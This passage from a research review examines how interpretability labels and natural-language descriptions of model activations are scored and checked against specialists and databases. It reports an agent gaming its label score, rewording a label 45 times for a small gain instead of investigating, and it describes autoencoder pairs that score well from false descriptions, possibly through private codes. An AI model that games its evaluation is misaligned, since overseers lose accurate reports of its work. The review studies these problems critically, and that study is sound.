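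Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the machine labels and scored all the labels. Labels in its own style may have been easier for it to apply. Testing with a second model, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, would have shown whether this affected the scores.

Optimising for the scores made the agent's research worse. On one feature, it tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2 percent gain, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, because learning more about a feature's output didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

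The humans in this comparison were interpretability researchers, and the study did not test whether a virologist or a chemist would write better labels for features in their own field. The scoring problem would probably affect these specialists too, because their labels are likely to contain the kind of qualification that lowered the researchers' scores, such as "this class, except when the passage concerns a related one". A developer who kept only the highest-scoring labels could therefore discard the specialist's.

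### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders need a different test, because they describe a whole activation without dividing it into features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of the pair from copies of the model under study. The half that writes the description, called the verbaliser, receives the activation in a place where a word would normally go. If the other half, the reconstructor, turns the description of an activation $h$ into $\hat{h}$, and the average activation is $\bar{h}$, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

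$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always gave the average, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pairs for Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training cannot start from plain copies, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and write down what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. They trained both halves on these summaries, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then rewarded the verbaliser whenever its description led to a good reconstruction, and used a penalty to keep its writing close to the original style.

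Some evidence suggests that the descriptions carry information in their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which would be surprising if the pair relied on a hidden code. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in the description, reconstructed both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

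Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage didn't mention. False claims usually stay close to the passage's subject, as this one did. For the Opus 4.6 pair, about 64 percent of claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about finer details. A specialist label usually depends on the finer details, such as which virus or which compound.

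Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may add inferences that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace a phrase in the description to a particular part of the activation.

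### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A pair can score well even when nearly everything it writes is false. Researchers showed this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, by asking Claude for deliberately untrue starting summaries. The finished pair scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a pair that started from honest summaries. Claude also compared the descriptions with the passages and judged 99.3 percent of the first pair's statements implausible. For the second pair, the figure was 92.4 percent, up from 79 percent before the reward training.

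The same training did remove useless text. When every starting summary ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, the verbaliser dropped that sentence within 100 training steps. False statements remained, perhaps because they still varied with the passage in ways the reconstructor could use. The false summaries still usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word may carry much of the information. The experiment used one small, older model and less training data than Anthropic's version, so the percentages may not apply to Claude.

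Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four pairs that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were contradicted by the source passage or had no support in it. The descriptions were still useful, because a language model that saw only the description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. For example, one description of a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

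These percentages are based on whether the source text supports each claim, so they may overstate the errors. A correct claim that the model was planning to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the passage didn't yet contain the word. Lek and colleagues also retrained three pairs and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate in its Claude pairs. Neither result suggests that a higher reconstruction score makes a claim more trustworthy.

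Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims one at a time. For a claim $c$ in a description $z$, Dingeto changed only that claim to a false alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and measured how far the reconstruction score $\tilde{r}$ fell:

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

If the score barely moves, the reconstruction doesn't depend on the claim. Of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen pair, only about 2 percent noticeably changed the score. This is a lower bound on the share that the reconstruction depends on, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. The test therefore can't lend much support to the other 98 percent of claims.

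Dingeto also found private codes in small artificial settings where the truth was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the pair settled on some false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording but could still use the true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of private codes in their pairs, so it remains uncertain whether large models develop them.

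### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that the test requires a single best guess. They scale every activation to length one. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that a description could refer to, the smallest possible expected error is $2 - 2\|\mu\|$. Suppose a description narrows the possibilities from the four compass directions to east or west. Both sets of directions average to zero, so the description gets no credit for ruling out north and south.

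Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and asks the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the description. A description that narrows the answer to east or west now helps, because the reconstructor can tell that a noisy reading between north and east must be east. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma and from 81 to 73 percent for the Swiss model Apertus. The descriptions were similarly useful, but most of their claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues note that their reward doesn't guarantee true descriptions, and that they relied on a language model to judge them.

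Dingeto's repair, RECAP, changes the model under study. During training, extra components learn to read chosen facts from the model's activations, which pushes it to store those facts in an easily readable form. A separate simple classifier can then check the verbaliser's claims about them. On Pythia-160M, a small model, the classifier ranked a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. But the verbaliser got the chosen facts right less than half the time. Someone also has to choose the facts before training, so the method can't check an unexpected claim about a model that already exists.

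Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test for an explanation. They imagine a description made up of a list of words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and a claim that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to identify the activation, so the reconstructor can succeed whether or not the claim about what the activation does is true.

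Šekrst and Geld want reports to keep the two parts separate, give the known error rate, and mark any claim about what an activation does as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening in the model. Anthropic already checks its descriptions by other methods, but Šekrst and Geld reply that there may be no independent record to check against for hidden goals or deception in a real model. Specialist subjects are more promising because people know a great deal about locks and viruses independently of the model.

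### How a wrong subject term can pass

Detection and fuzzing test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation. A label can pass these tests even if it names the wrong subject. Suppose the feature labelled "pin-tumbler locks" really responds to wafer locks, and neither the machine labeller nor the scoring model can distinguish the two. The scoring model would accept all the passages about wafer locks as matches and reject the random passages, which have nothing to do with locks, so the false label would get a nearly perfect score.

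Close negatives would catch this mistake if the scoring model treats the two kinds of lock as the same. It would then also accept passages about real pin-tumbler locks, on which the feature is inactive, and the score would drop. But if the model swaps the two names, it would still sort every passage correctly, and the score would not reveal the mistake.

A second scoring model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and models trained on much the same web pages may well share it. Checking whether labellers agree has the same weakness. *DECODE* collects three independently written labels for each feature, including some from GPT and Gemini models, and gives high scores to descriptions on which they broadly agree, but three labellers with the same misunderstanding about locks would agree as closely as three that were right.

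The verbaliser and reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder could consistently use "pin-tumbler" for wafer locks and still rebuild the activation. A locksmith could spot the error from a few of the passages. How often a language model would also spot it depends on how closely its judgements match a specialist's, and none of these scores measures that.

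## How far language models and specialists agree

The personality experiment is the closest published test of whether a language model can stand in for a specialist. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which of 723 candidate features controlled a trait. They steered each feature at several strengths and collected the answers that the model under study gave. A judge then decided whether the answers were coherent and whether they shifted clearly towards one end of the trait as the strength changed.

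Three psychologists judged all 723 candidates independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large model from Alibaba, judged the same candidates. The psychologists accepted 138 and the model accepted 286, with 103 on both lists. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
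| Model accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Of the 286 features the model chose, the psychologists judged only 103 valid, or 36 percent. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model found 74.64 percent of the 138 features the psychologists considered valid, but that figure doesn't reflect the 183 it wrongly accepted.

### What 70 percent agreement is worth

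The model and the psychologists gave the same verdict on 505 candidates (70 percent), accepting 103 and rejecting 402. A judge that rejected every candidate would have agreed with the psychologists more often, on 585 candidates (81 percent), because most of the candidates were invalid.

Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement that would occur by chance if each judge kept the same overall acceptance rate but handed out verdicts at random:

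$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two random judges would both accept a candidate, or both reject it, with probability

$$p_e = \frac{286}{723}\cdot\frac{138}{723} + \frac{437}{723}\cdot\frac{585}{723} \approx 0.565$$

so that

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.698 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.31$$

A judge that rejected everything would have a kappa of 0. Before their discussion, the psychologists agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 overall, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. Their figure uses a version of kappa for three raters, so it isn't strictly comparable with the model's, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. The comparison may even favor the model, since the model's answers were scored against a consensus, which should contain fewer mistakes than one psychologist's first answers.

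The model was still useful as a filter. Its list was 60 percent shorter than the full one, and the share of valid features rose from 19 to 36 percent. That would suit a researcher who wants a few working features and can check each of them. Missing a quarter of the valid features is a bigger problem for an assessor looking for signs of a dangerous capability. In their final procedure, Zhang and colleagues have a psychologist audit the model's verdicts and refer uncertain cases to a panel of three.

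These numbers come from one model judging one harmless subject. The task also concerned the output claim, not the subject claim. Judging a change of tone across several answers may well be harder than telling one kind of lock from another, so the kappa of 0.31 doesn't apply directly to labels about locks or viruses.

Agreement was much higher in a feature-sorting task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which kinds of feature best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the features of two models into five categories: meaning, grammar, individual words, next-word prediction, and everything else. For example, a feature active on "terrified of the dark" belongs under meaning, and one active on the word "who" in "the man who came" belongs under grammar.

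Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked 500 features per layer, 100 from each category. The check gave a kappa of 0.81, with disagreement on 14 percent of the features. The students moved 11 percent of the features that GPT-4 had placed in the "meaning" category to another category. With five categories of equal size, chance agreement is about 20 percent, so 86 percent agreement is far stronger evidence here than it would be in the personality experiment. Agreement was lowest for the remainder category, with a kappa of 0.58.

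The categories are very broad, though. Features for pin-tumbler locks and wafer locks both belong in the "meaning" category, so GPT-4 could sort every lock feature correctly without distinguishing between the two types of lock. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model to categorise another's features may introduce biases that both models share.

### Judging advice and documents

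More evidence comes from outside interpretability, where researchers often use a language model to grade another model's text. Much of it concerns models that are now old. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 compared the same pairs.

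GPT-4 preferred the same answer as the dietitians 64 percent of the time and the psychologists 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The dietitians agreed with one another 75 percent of the time and the psychologists 72 percent, so GPT-4's agreement with them was roughly halfway between guessing and the level of a fellow expert. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised both of its figures by four points, but lowered agreement on which mental-health answer was clearer from 70 to 40 percent.

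The experts and GPT-4 also gave different reasons. Dietitians objected to outdated or misleading claims about nutrients, and one psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and repeated details from the answers. It tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a worried client could follow. If a model used to check interpretations has the same tendency, it might choose a technical-sounding label over a correct one.

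*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on a much larger collection, with nine chatbot responses and one human response to each of 1,000 conversations. The models and three experts with psychiatric training rated each response on seven qualities. The models consistently gave higher scores than the experts. The models' ratings were reliable for guidance and informativeness, less precise for empathy, and sometimes unreliable for safety and relevance.

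Badawi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agreement. A judge is consistent with the experts if it ranks the chatbots in the same order, and agrees with them in absolute terms if it also gives similar scores. A judge that added a point to every expert score would be perfectly consistent, but might pass responses that the experts would fail. The researchers averaged each judge's scores over all 1,000 conversations before comparing them, to reduce noise. Good reliability on this measure therefore means that a model can tell which chatbot is better overall. It is weak evidence that the model judges individual responses correctly, which is what checking labels requires.

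Sorting documents is closer to checking labels than rating advice is. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 1,000 items that experts had already annotated, drawn from five collections in finance, law and biomedicine. The models annotated the items using the experts' written guidelines. Without special prompting, the four models that didn't reason at length before answering averaged between 64 and 69 percent accuracy. Two reasoning models did slightly better, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

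Agreement can vary widely within a single field, which the averages don't show. The four models scored between 83.5 and 86.5 percent on one of the two legal collections and between 43 and 47 percent on the other. Whether a study found that a model "agrees with lawyers" would therefore have depended on which collection it used. The same could easily be true in virology, where a model might reliably recognise the name of a virus but misjudge the purpose of an experiment on it.

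Tseng and colleagues also let groups of three models discuss their answers for up to two rounds. Accuracy improved and the models reached near-perfect agreement with one another, but many of the answers they agreed on were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first answer, even when another model had the right one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more often but sometimes abandoned correct answers. Consensus among models is therefore weak evidence of what an expert would say.

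### When there is a written definition

The highest agreement with specialists comes from drug research. A bioassay is an experiment that measures a substance's effect on a biological system, such as an isolated protein, a cell culture or a whole organism. Public databases hold about two million bioassay records, many of which don't state what kind of system the experiment used. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to identify the kind of system from the text of each record.

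On 1,097 records, the models' majority choice matched the label in ChEMBL, a database that specialists maintain, 96 percent of the time. Unlike the judges of dietary advice, the models had a published definition of each category, which the researchers included in the prompt. When the researchers removed the definitions, GPT-4o changed about 4 percent of its answers and Gemini 3.6 Flash changed almost 11 percent, often away from the specialists' labels.

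The score also depends on whose labels count as correct. For a second set of 226 records, the models' majority choice matched the labels that outside contributors had added to the PubChem database 65 percent of the time. The same choices matched 86 percent of the available labels in BARD, a smaller collection that scientists from the original experiments had reviewed.

Rare categories caused a similar problem. The first set contained only eight records that ChEMBL assigned to its two rarest categories, and the models' answers almost never matched ChEMBL's on these. When van Weesep and colleagues checked the eight by hand, they found that BARD contradicted ChEMBL and supported the models on seven, and an expert did so on the eighth. A low score on an unusual subject may therefore come from errors in the specialists' labels, and someone has to read the records to find out.

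### Severity ratings in computer security

Claude Mythos Preview searched widely used software for security flaws and rated the severity of each. As part of this work, professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

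That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the ratings were distributed. Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the contractors, and if the model and the contractors both rated nearly all the reports critical, they would often have agreed by chance. The model's rating may also have influenced the contractors if they could see it. Schneier pointed out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public did not know how often the model reported flaws that did not exist.

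Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) answered Schneier's question, with less favourable results for the ratings. Independent firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had by then assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, but that only 1,094 (62.4 percent) deserved a high or critical rating. They lowered almost a third of the real flaws to medium or below. Exact matches with the model's ratings can only be among the 1,094, so exact agreement was at most 62.4 percent, clearly lower than among the first 198.

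Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports an analysis by Echo, a software security company, of 27 flaws that had received public identifiers. The model's severity rating matched the one from independent scoring and the software's maintainers for only 13 flaws. It was too high for another 13 and too low for one. Of the eight flaws the model had rated critical, only one kept that rating. Echo also notes that the findings sent for review were probably not a random sample, so nobody knows how accurate the model was on the roughly 21,000 findings that outsiders had not examined.

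The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing automated tasks, as critical. The maintainers downgraded it to low, at 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model had found a real flaw but overestimated how much it would help an attacker, which depends on how people run the software and can be hard to tell from the code.

In the terms used for feature labels, the model did well on the subject claim and much worse on the harm claim. Most of its errors were in the same direction, so a hazard assessment that relied on similar judgements might overstate the danger. It would be unwise to count on that, because we can't tell from one small set of published flaws how a model would err in biology.

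### When the specialist is wrong

All these comparisons treat the specialist's answer as the standard, but specialists make mistakes. Van Weesep and colleagues tested this by sending 17 disputed bioassay records to a senior curator at a pharmaceutical company, who classified them without seeing the models' answers. The curator's initial classification matched the majority of the models on six records. On another six, the curator accepted the models' answer after reading the evidence they cited. The curator found the models' answer plausible on four others but wouldn't settle on a label, and rejected it on one.

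In one of the cases where the curator came to agree with the models, the record's title described a "cell-based" test of substances that might kill a common yeast. The curator had first chosen the cell-based category. The models chose the category for whole organisms because the official definition places single-celled organisms there, a rule the curator had overlooked.

The models broke the same rule in the case they got wrong, a record about the parasite that causes malaria, which is also a single-celled organism. Several models quoted the text saying so and then chose the cell-based category anyway. The curator noticed that the test used a living organism and chose the correct category. Someone who checked only whether the models had cited accurate evidence would have approved the wrong answer.

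Anyone can check the yeast case independently by looking up the definition. The other cases in which the curator changed their mind are harder to interpret, because a fluent explanation can persuade people whether or not it is correct. The results also don't show how often specialists are wrong in general, because they come from a single curator who looked mainly at records where the models disagreed with existing labels.

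Some disagreements have no single right answer. In a second exercise, the curator reviewed 11 records to decide how each experiment had detected its results. The curator judged that the text didn't contain enough information to tell for six records, and that more than one answer was acceptable for three. The models gave a best guess for each of the six, but with low confidence. A table that listed the labels without the confidence levels would make those guesses look as certain as the rest.

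Questions that specialists write to test AI also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions across many academic subjects. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published research, using human reviewers and its own software. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 percent were incorrect or misleading. The exam's own reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

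That rate probably exaggerates how often specialists are wrong in ordinary work. The organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer. A question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. But the same thing could happen when someone looks for difficult cases to test machine labellers, because the cases where the machine disagrees with the specialist will include an unusually large share of the specialist's mistakes.

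Specialists often disagree with one another. Two dietitians disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs of answers, and so did two psychologists. In the personality experiment, experts decided which aspect of a trait each situation would bring out, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.93, depending on the trait. Of the 236 bioassay records that BARD and ChEMBL had in common, 24 had different labels. These rates are a realistic target for a model. A model that agreed with a dietitian 75 percent of the time would do about as well as another dietitian, and not all of the disagreements would be the model's errors.

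### Models that outscore virologists

The strongest reason to doubt that specialists are needed is that models now do better than they do on tests of specialist knowledge. The AI company Reflection gave four such tests to 13 models whose weights anyone can download, including its own model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the results with scores from human experts:

| Test | Questions | Human reference | Beam | Best model |
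|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3 percent on the pathogen test. The human reference score on that test is higher than the median expert's score, and the experts had an advantage because they answered only questions in their own areas. The 13 models did not include the strongest available, because the leading American companies keep their models' weights private.

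The scoring understates how much the experts know. Except in World-Class Biology, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer gets credit only if it includes all the true ones and none of the false ones. If someone judges each of six statements correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, they get the whole question right with probability $q^6$. A score of 21 percent then corresponds to being right about roughly 77 percent of the statements, and 52 percent corresponds to about 90 percent. Real errors aren't independent, so these conversions are rough. The models are still clearly ahead, but an expert who scores 21 percent can be right about most of the statements.

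These results weaken one common argument for human review. If a label depends on a fact that is well known in the literature but outside a virologist's area, a strong model may be more likely than the virologist to get it right. A company that hired any available virologist to check its labels might get worse answers than it would from a second model.

These test results don't show that a model can check labels as well as it answers questions. In a test, someone else has already chosen the statements worth considering, whereas a person checking a label about a class of virus has to think of the alternatives unaided. The Beam report warns that the tests don't measure how well someone carries out laboratory work. Interpreting an unfamiliar passage is a different skill from both laboratory work and answering test questions.

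Tseng and colleagues started from this contrast. Models at the time were already passing professional exams but fell well short when asked to annotate documents as an expert would. Today's models would probably do better on those documents, but there is still reason to test the two skills separately. A more recent example is the model that accepted 183 invalid personality features on a task where the hard part was judging whether a change was clear enough to count.

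The tests also depend on specialists. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and a model's score is meaningful only if the experts' answers are right. World-Class Biology asks for free-form answers, which three language models graded using a marking guide that experts wrote for each question. The same three models also took the test, although one of the graders was a compressed version of the model tested.

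That arrangement matters because models may rate their own work too highly. To guard against this, Badawi and colleagues excluded every rating that a model gave to a chatbot from its own family. When checking labels, a model with this bias would overrate those written by itself or another model in its family, and might underrate a specialist's correction.

### Accuracy and independence

A checker's usefulness depends on both its average accuracy and whether it makes the same mistakes as the machine labeller, so a more knowledgeable checker can be the worse choice. Suppose a machine labeller writes 1,000 labels and 100 of them are wrong. A specialist who overlooks 30 percent of errors would leave 30 wrong labels. A second model might know more than the specialist overall, but if it shares 60 of the labeller's 100 mistakes, it would leave at least 60. These numbers are invented, and nobody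 has published the real ones for specialist labels.

The bioassay study gives some reason to expect models to share mistakes. Although the seven models came from several companies, every pair had a kappa above 0.9 on the main set of records. When one model was wrong, others often were too, as with the malaria parasite, where the curator caught the error.

Specialists also share mistakes, because they learn from the same textbooks. In the bioassay study, a title initially misled the curator and could have misled many colleagues. A model that applies the definition more carefully can catch this kind of mistake. The study's best results came when the models pointed to evidence and the curator decided whether it supported the label. The models cost between $3 and $9 per 1,000 records, so they could check every record. Van Weesep and colleagues suggest sending the curator only the records where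 the models disagree with a trusted label or report low confidence. That would save a great deal of work, but it would miss any error that the models made confidently and the trusted label shared.

None of these studies had virologists check labels that a general-purpose language model had written for features. The nearest comparisons gave very different results: kappa was 0.31 when psychologists judged features, and agreement was 96 percent when curators judged bioassay records. Labels in virology could resemble either. Virologists maintain an official classification that a model or a person can consult, so a label that names a class of virus is more like the bioassay categories. Labelling a feature as tracking "making a virus more dangerous" is more like judging personality or the severity of a software flaw, where the models have been much less reliable.

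## Checking labels against databases, experiments and running code

Researchers can also test a label without asking a specialist to judge it. If a feature is labelled "zinc-binding site", a researcher can look up where zinc binds in thousands of proteins and count how often the feature is active there. Chemists and programmers have similar checks.

Most published examples in biology and chemistry come from models that read proteins, genes or molecules instead of prose. Sparse autoencoders work the same way on these models, except that a token is an amino acid, a gene or an atom. The labels are easier to check because they describe physical things that people have already catalogued.

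### Matching features to a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long. A protein language model learns by predicting amino acids that researchers have hidden from it. In the Swiss-Prot database, curators record what biologists know about individual proteins, such as which amino acids bind a metal and which stretches form a domain, a unit with its own structure or function.

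Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared the features of a small protein model, ESM-2, with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot. For each feature and concept they calculated precision $P$, recall $R$ and a combined score, $F_1$:

$$P = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the concept}}{\text{all active amino acids}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{domains containing an active amino acid}}{\text{all domains of that kind}}$$

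$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall counts whole domains because a feature often picks out a small part of one. For example, one feature is active on two amino acids in each domain of a certain kind of DNA-cutting enzyme, and nowhere else. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall is 1 when counted by domain but would be only 0.011 if counted by amino acid.

A feature matched a concept if its $F_1$ was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 of 10,240 features (about 25 percent) matched at least one concept. Simon and Zou put the share across layers at less than 20 percent. Individual neurons had at most 46 matches in a layer. The feature matches depend on something the model learned. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, none of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds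 still tracked single amino acids.

A match is still a fairly loose standard. If a feature is active somewhere in every domain of the right kind, its recall is 1, and its $F_1$ is above 0.5 as long as its precision is above one third. Almost two thirds of the amino acids on which it is active could therefore lie outside the concept it is named after.

This happened to some extent with three features that all matched the same type of barrel-shaped receptor. One had an $F_1$ of 0.998 and was active almost only on that receptor. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, were active on barrel-shaped proteins in general. Someone who saw only the labels would think the features were interchangeable.

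Other researchers have used Swiss-Prot and similar records differently. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained simple predictors on a protein model's features to find which ones help predict known properties, such as whether a protein tolerates heat or where in the cell it works. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes how Onkar Gujral and colleagues used Claude to compare features with each protein's known family, function and location, then describe the matches in plain English. The features most often corresponded to protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

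Testing against more concepts doesn't necessarily produce more matches. *RumiFold* (2026) tested features against more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts on 100,000 proteins. Only 13.7 percent of the features in its main model qualified for a label, compared with 21.3 percent for the protein model that supplies its input and 1.1 percent for an untrained autoencoder.

### Gaps, novelty and copied labels

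When a feature doesn't match a database, the error may be in the database. Simon and Zou found a feature that was active on one amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix box recorded in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, did list a Nudix box for the remaining protein, so the mismatch came from a missing annotation in Swiss-Prot.

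Such gaps are common. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) matched features against more than 20 annotation sources and found at least 491 missing entries of just one type, which describes the overall shape of a protein domain.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) measured how much gaps in a database can distort a score. It used a model's activations to predict which amino acids belong to a helix, a common coiled shape. The predictions had an $F_1$ of 0.41 against Swiss-Prot, which records only helices that have been determined by experiment, and 0.85 against a program that identifies helices from a protein's full three-dimensional structure. Of the predictions that counted as false against Swiss-Prot, 90 percent were helices according to the program. The program used structures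 predicted by AlphaFold, another AI model, so the more complete standard wasn't purely experimental.

A low score against an incomplete database is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong. A high score is more informative, but is possible only for things that curators have recorded. For some subjects, they have recorded very little. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns in proteins listed only about 350 in 2025, because finding each one takes slow laboratory work.

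A feature that tracks something new to science may be hard to distinguish from one that tracks nothing in particular, because neither will match any existing annotation. Kim and Nam (2026) ran into this problem in *SAE-RNA* with a model of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells. They warn that without existing annotations it is hard to tell whether a feature reflects a meaningful pattern, something that merely accompanies the pattern, or noise.

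Machine labellers also write labels for these unmatched features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote detailed biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of one protein model. In *RumiFold*'s test of a model from the same family, almost four fifths of the features had no match in Swiss-Prot. If the proportion is similar for the model that GPT-5 labelled, Swiss-Prot could not confirm most of the descriptions.

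Simon and Zou tested such descriptions by having Claude describe 1,200 features, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72, and the descriptions predicted activation nearly as well for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly. Like detection scoring, though, this test can miss a wrong biological term.

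Databases also contain copied labels. Biologists have studied only a small fraction of known proteins in the laboratory, so curators and software often give a protein the same label as a similar, better-studied one. If the original label is wrong, the copies are too. A feature that responds to the shared sequence will match all of these labels, so a thousand apparent confirmations may come from a single experiment.

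### Turning a label into a prediction

The Boltz-1 study that found the false label about one end of a protein also examined what its AI judge was responding to. For each of 141 features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given four stretches of protein that activated the feature and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 34.3 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

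The researchers then tried a simple rule that used only which amino acids were highlighted in each stretch, and it was right 36.3 percent of the time. Of the 17 features that passed the test with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the judge largely responded to the identity of the amino acids. Claude also had the protein's name and nearby Swiss-Prot annotations but apparently made little use of them. No human judges took the test, so it isn't known whether a biologist would have done better.

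In a separate step, Claude wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers turned the descriptions of the 17 that passed into predictions. A description such as "active on amino acids that hold zinc" covers both the type of amino acid, usually histidine or cysteine, and its role in binding zinc. Zinc sites consist mostly of those two amino acids, so a feature that responded to every histidine would appear to favour zinc sites even if it had nothing to do with zinc. The researchers therefore looked only at histidines and cysteines, and checked whether the feature was active more often on those that bind zinc.

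All 17 claims about amino acids held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about their role did. The four zinc features examined favoured zinc sites by a factor of 6 to 13. In the five role claims that failed, the description named the right amino acid but added a biological role that the data did not support. A biologist who recognised the amino acid might easily have accepted the role too.

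Much can be checked against a database this way without asking a specialist to judge the feature. However, someone with biological knowledge still had to match each description to a database category by hand. Some descriptions may also have failed because there was too little data, rather than because they were false.

### Gene activity and gene knockdowns

Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) catalogs more than 107,000 features from two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov checked whether the 20 genes that activated it most shared an entry in any of five databases more often than expected by chance.

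In Geneformer, between 41 and 55 percent of the features had no such annotation, depending on the layer. In scGPT the figure was about 69 percent. These shares look better than those for proteins, but the standards are very different:
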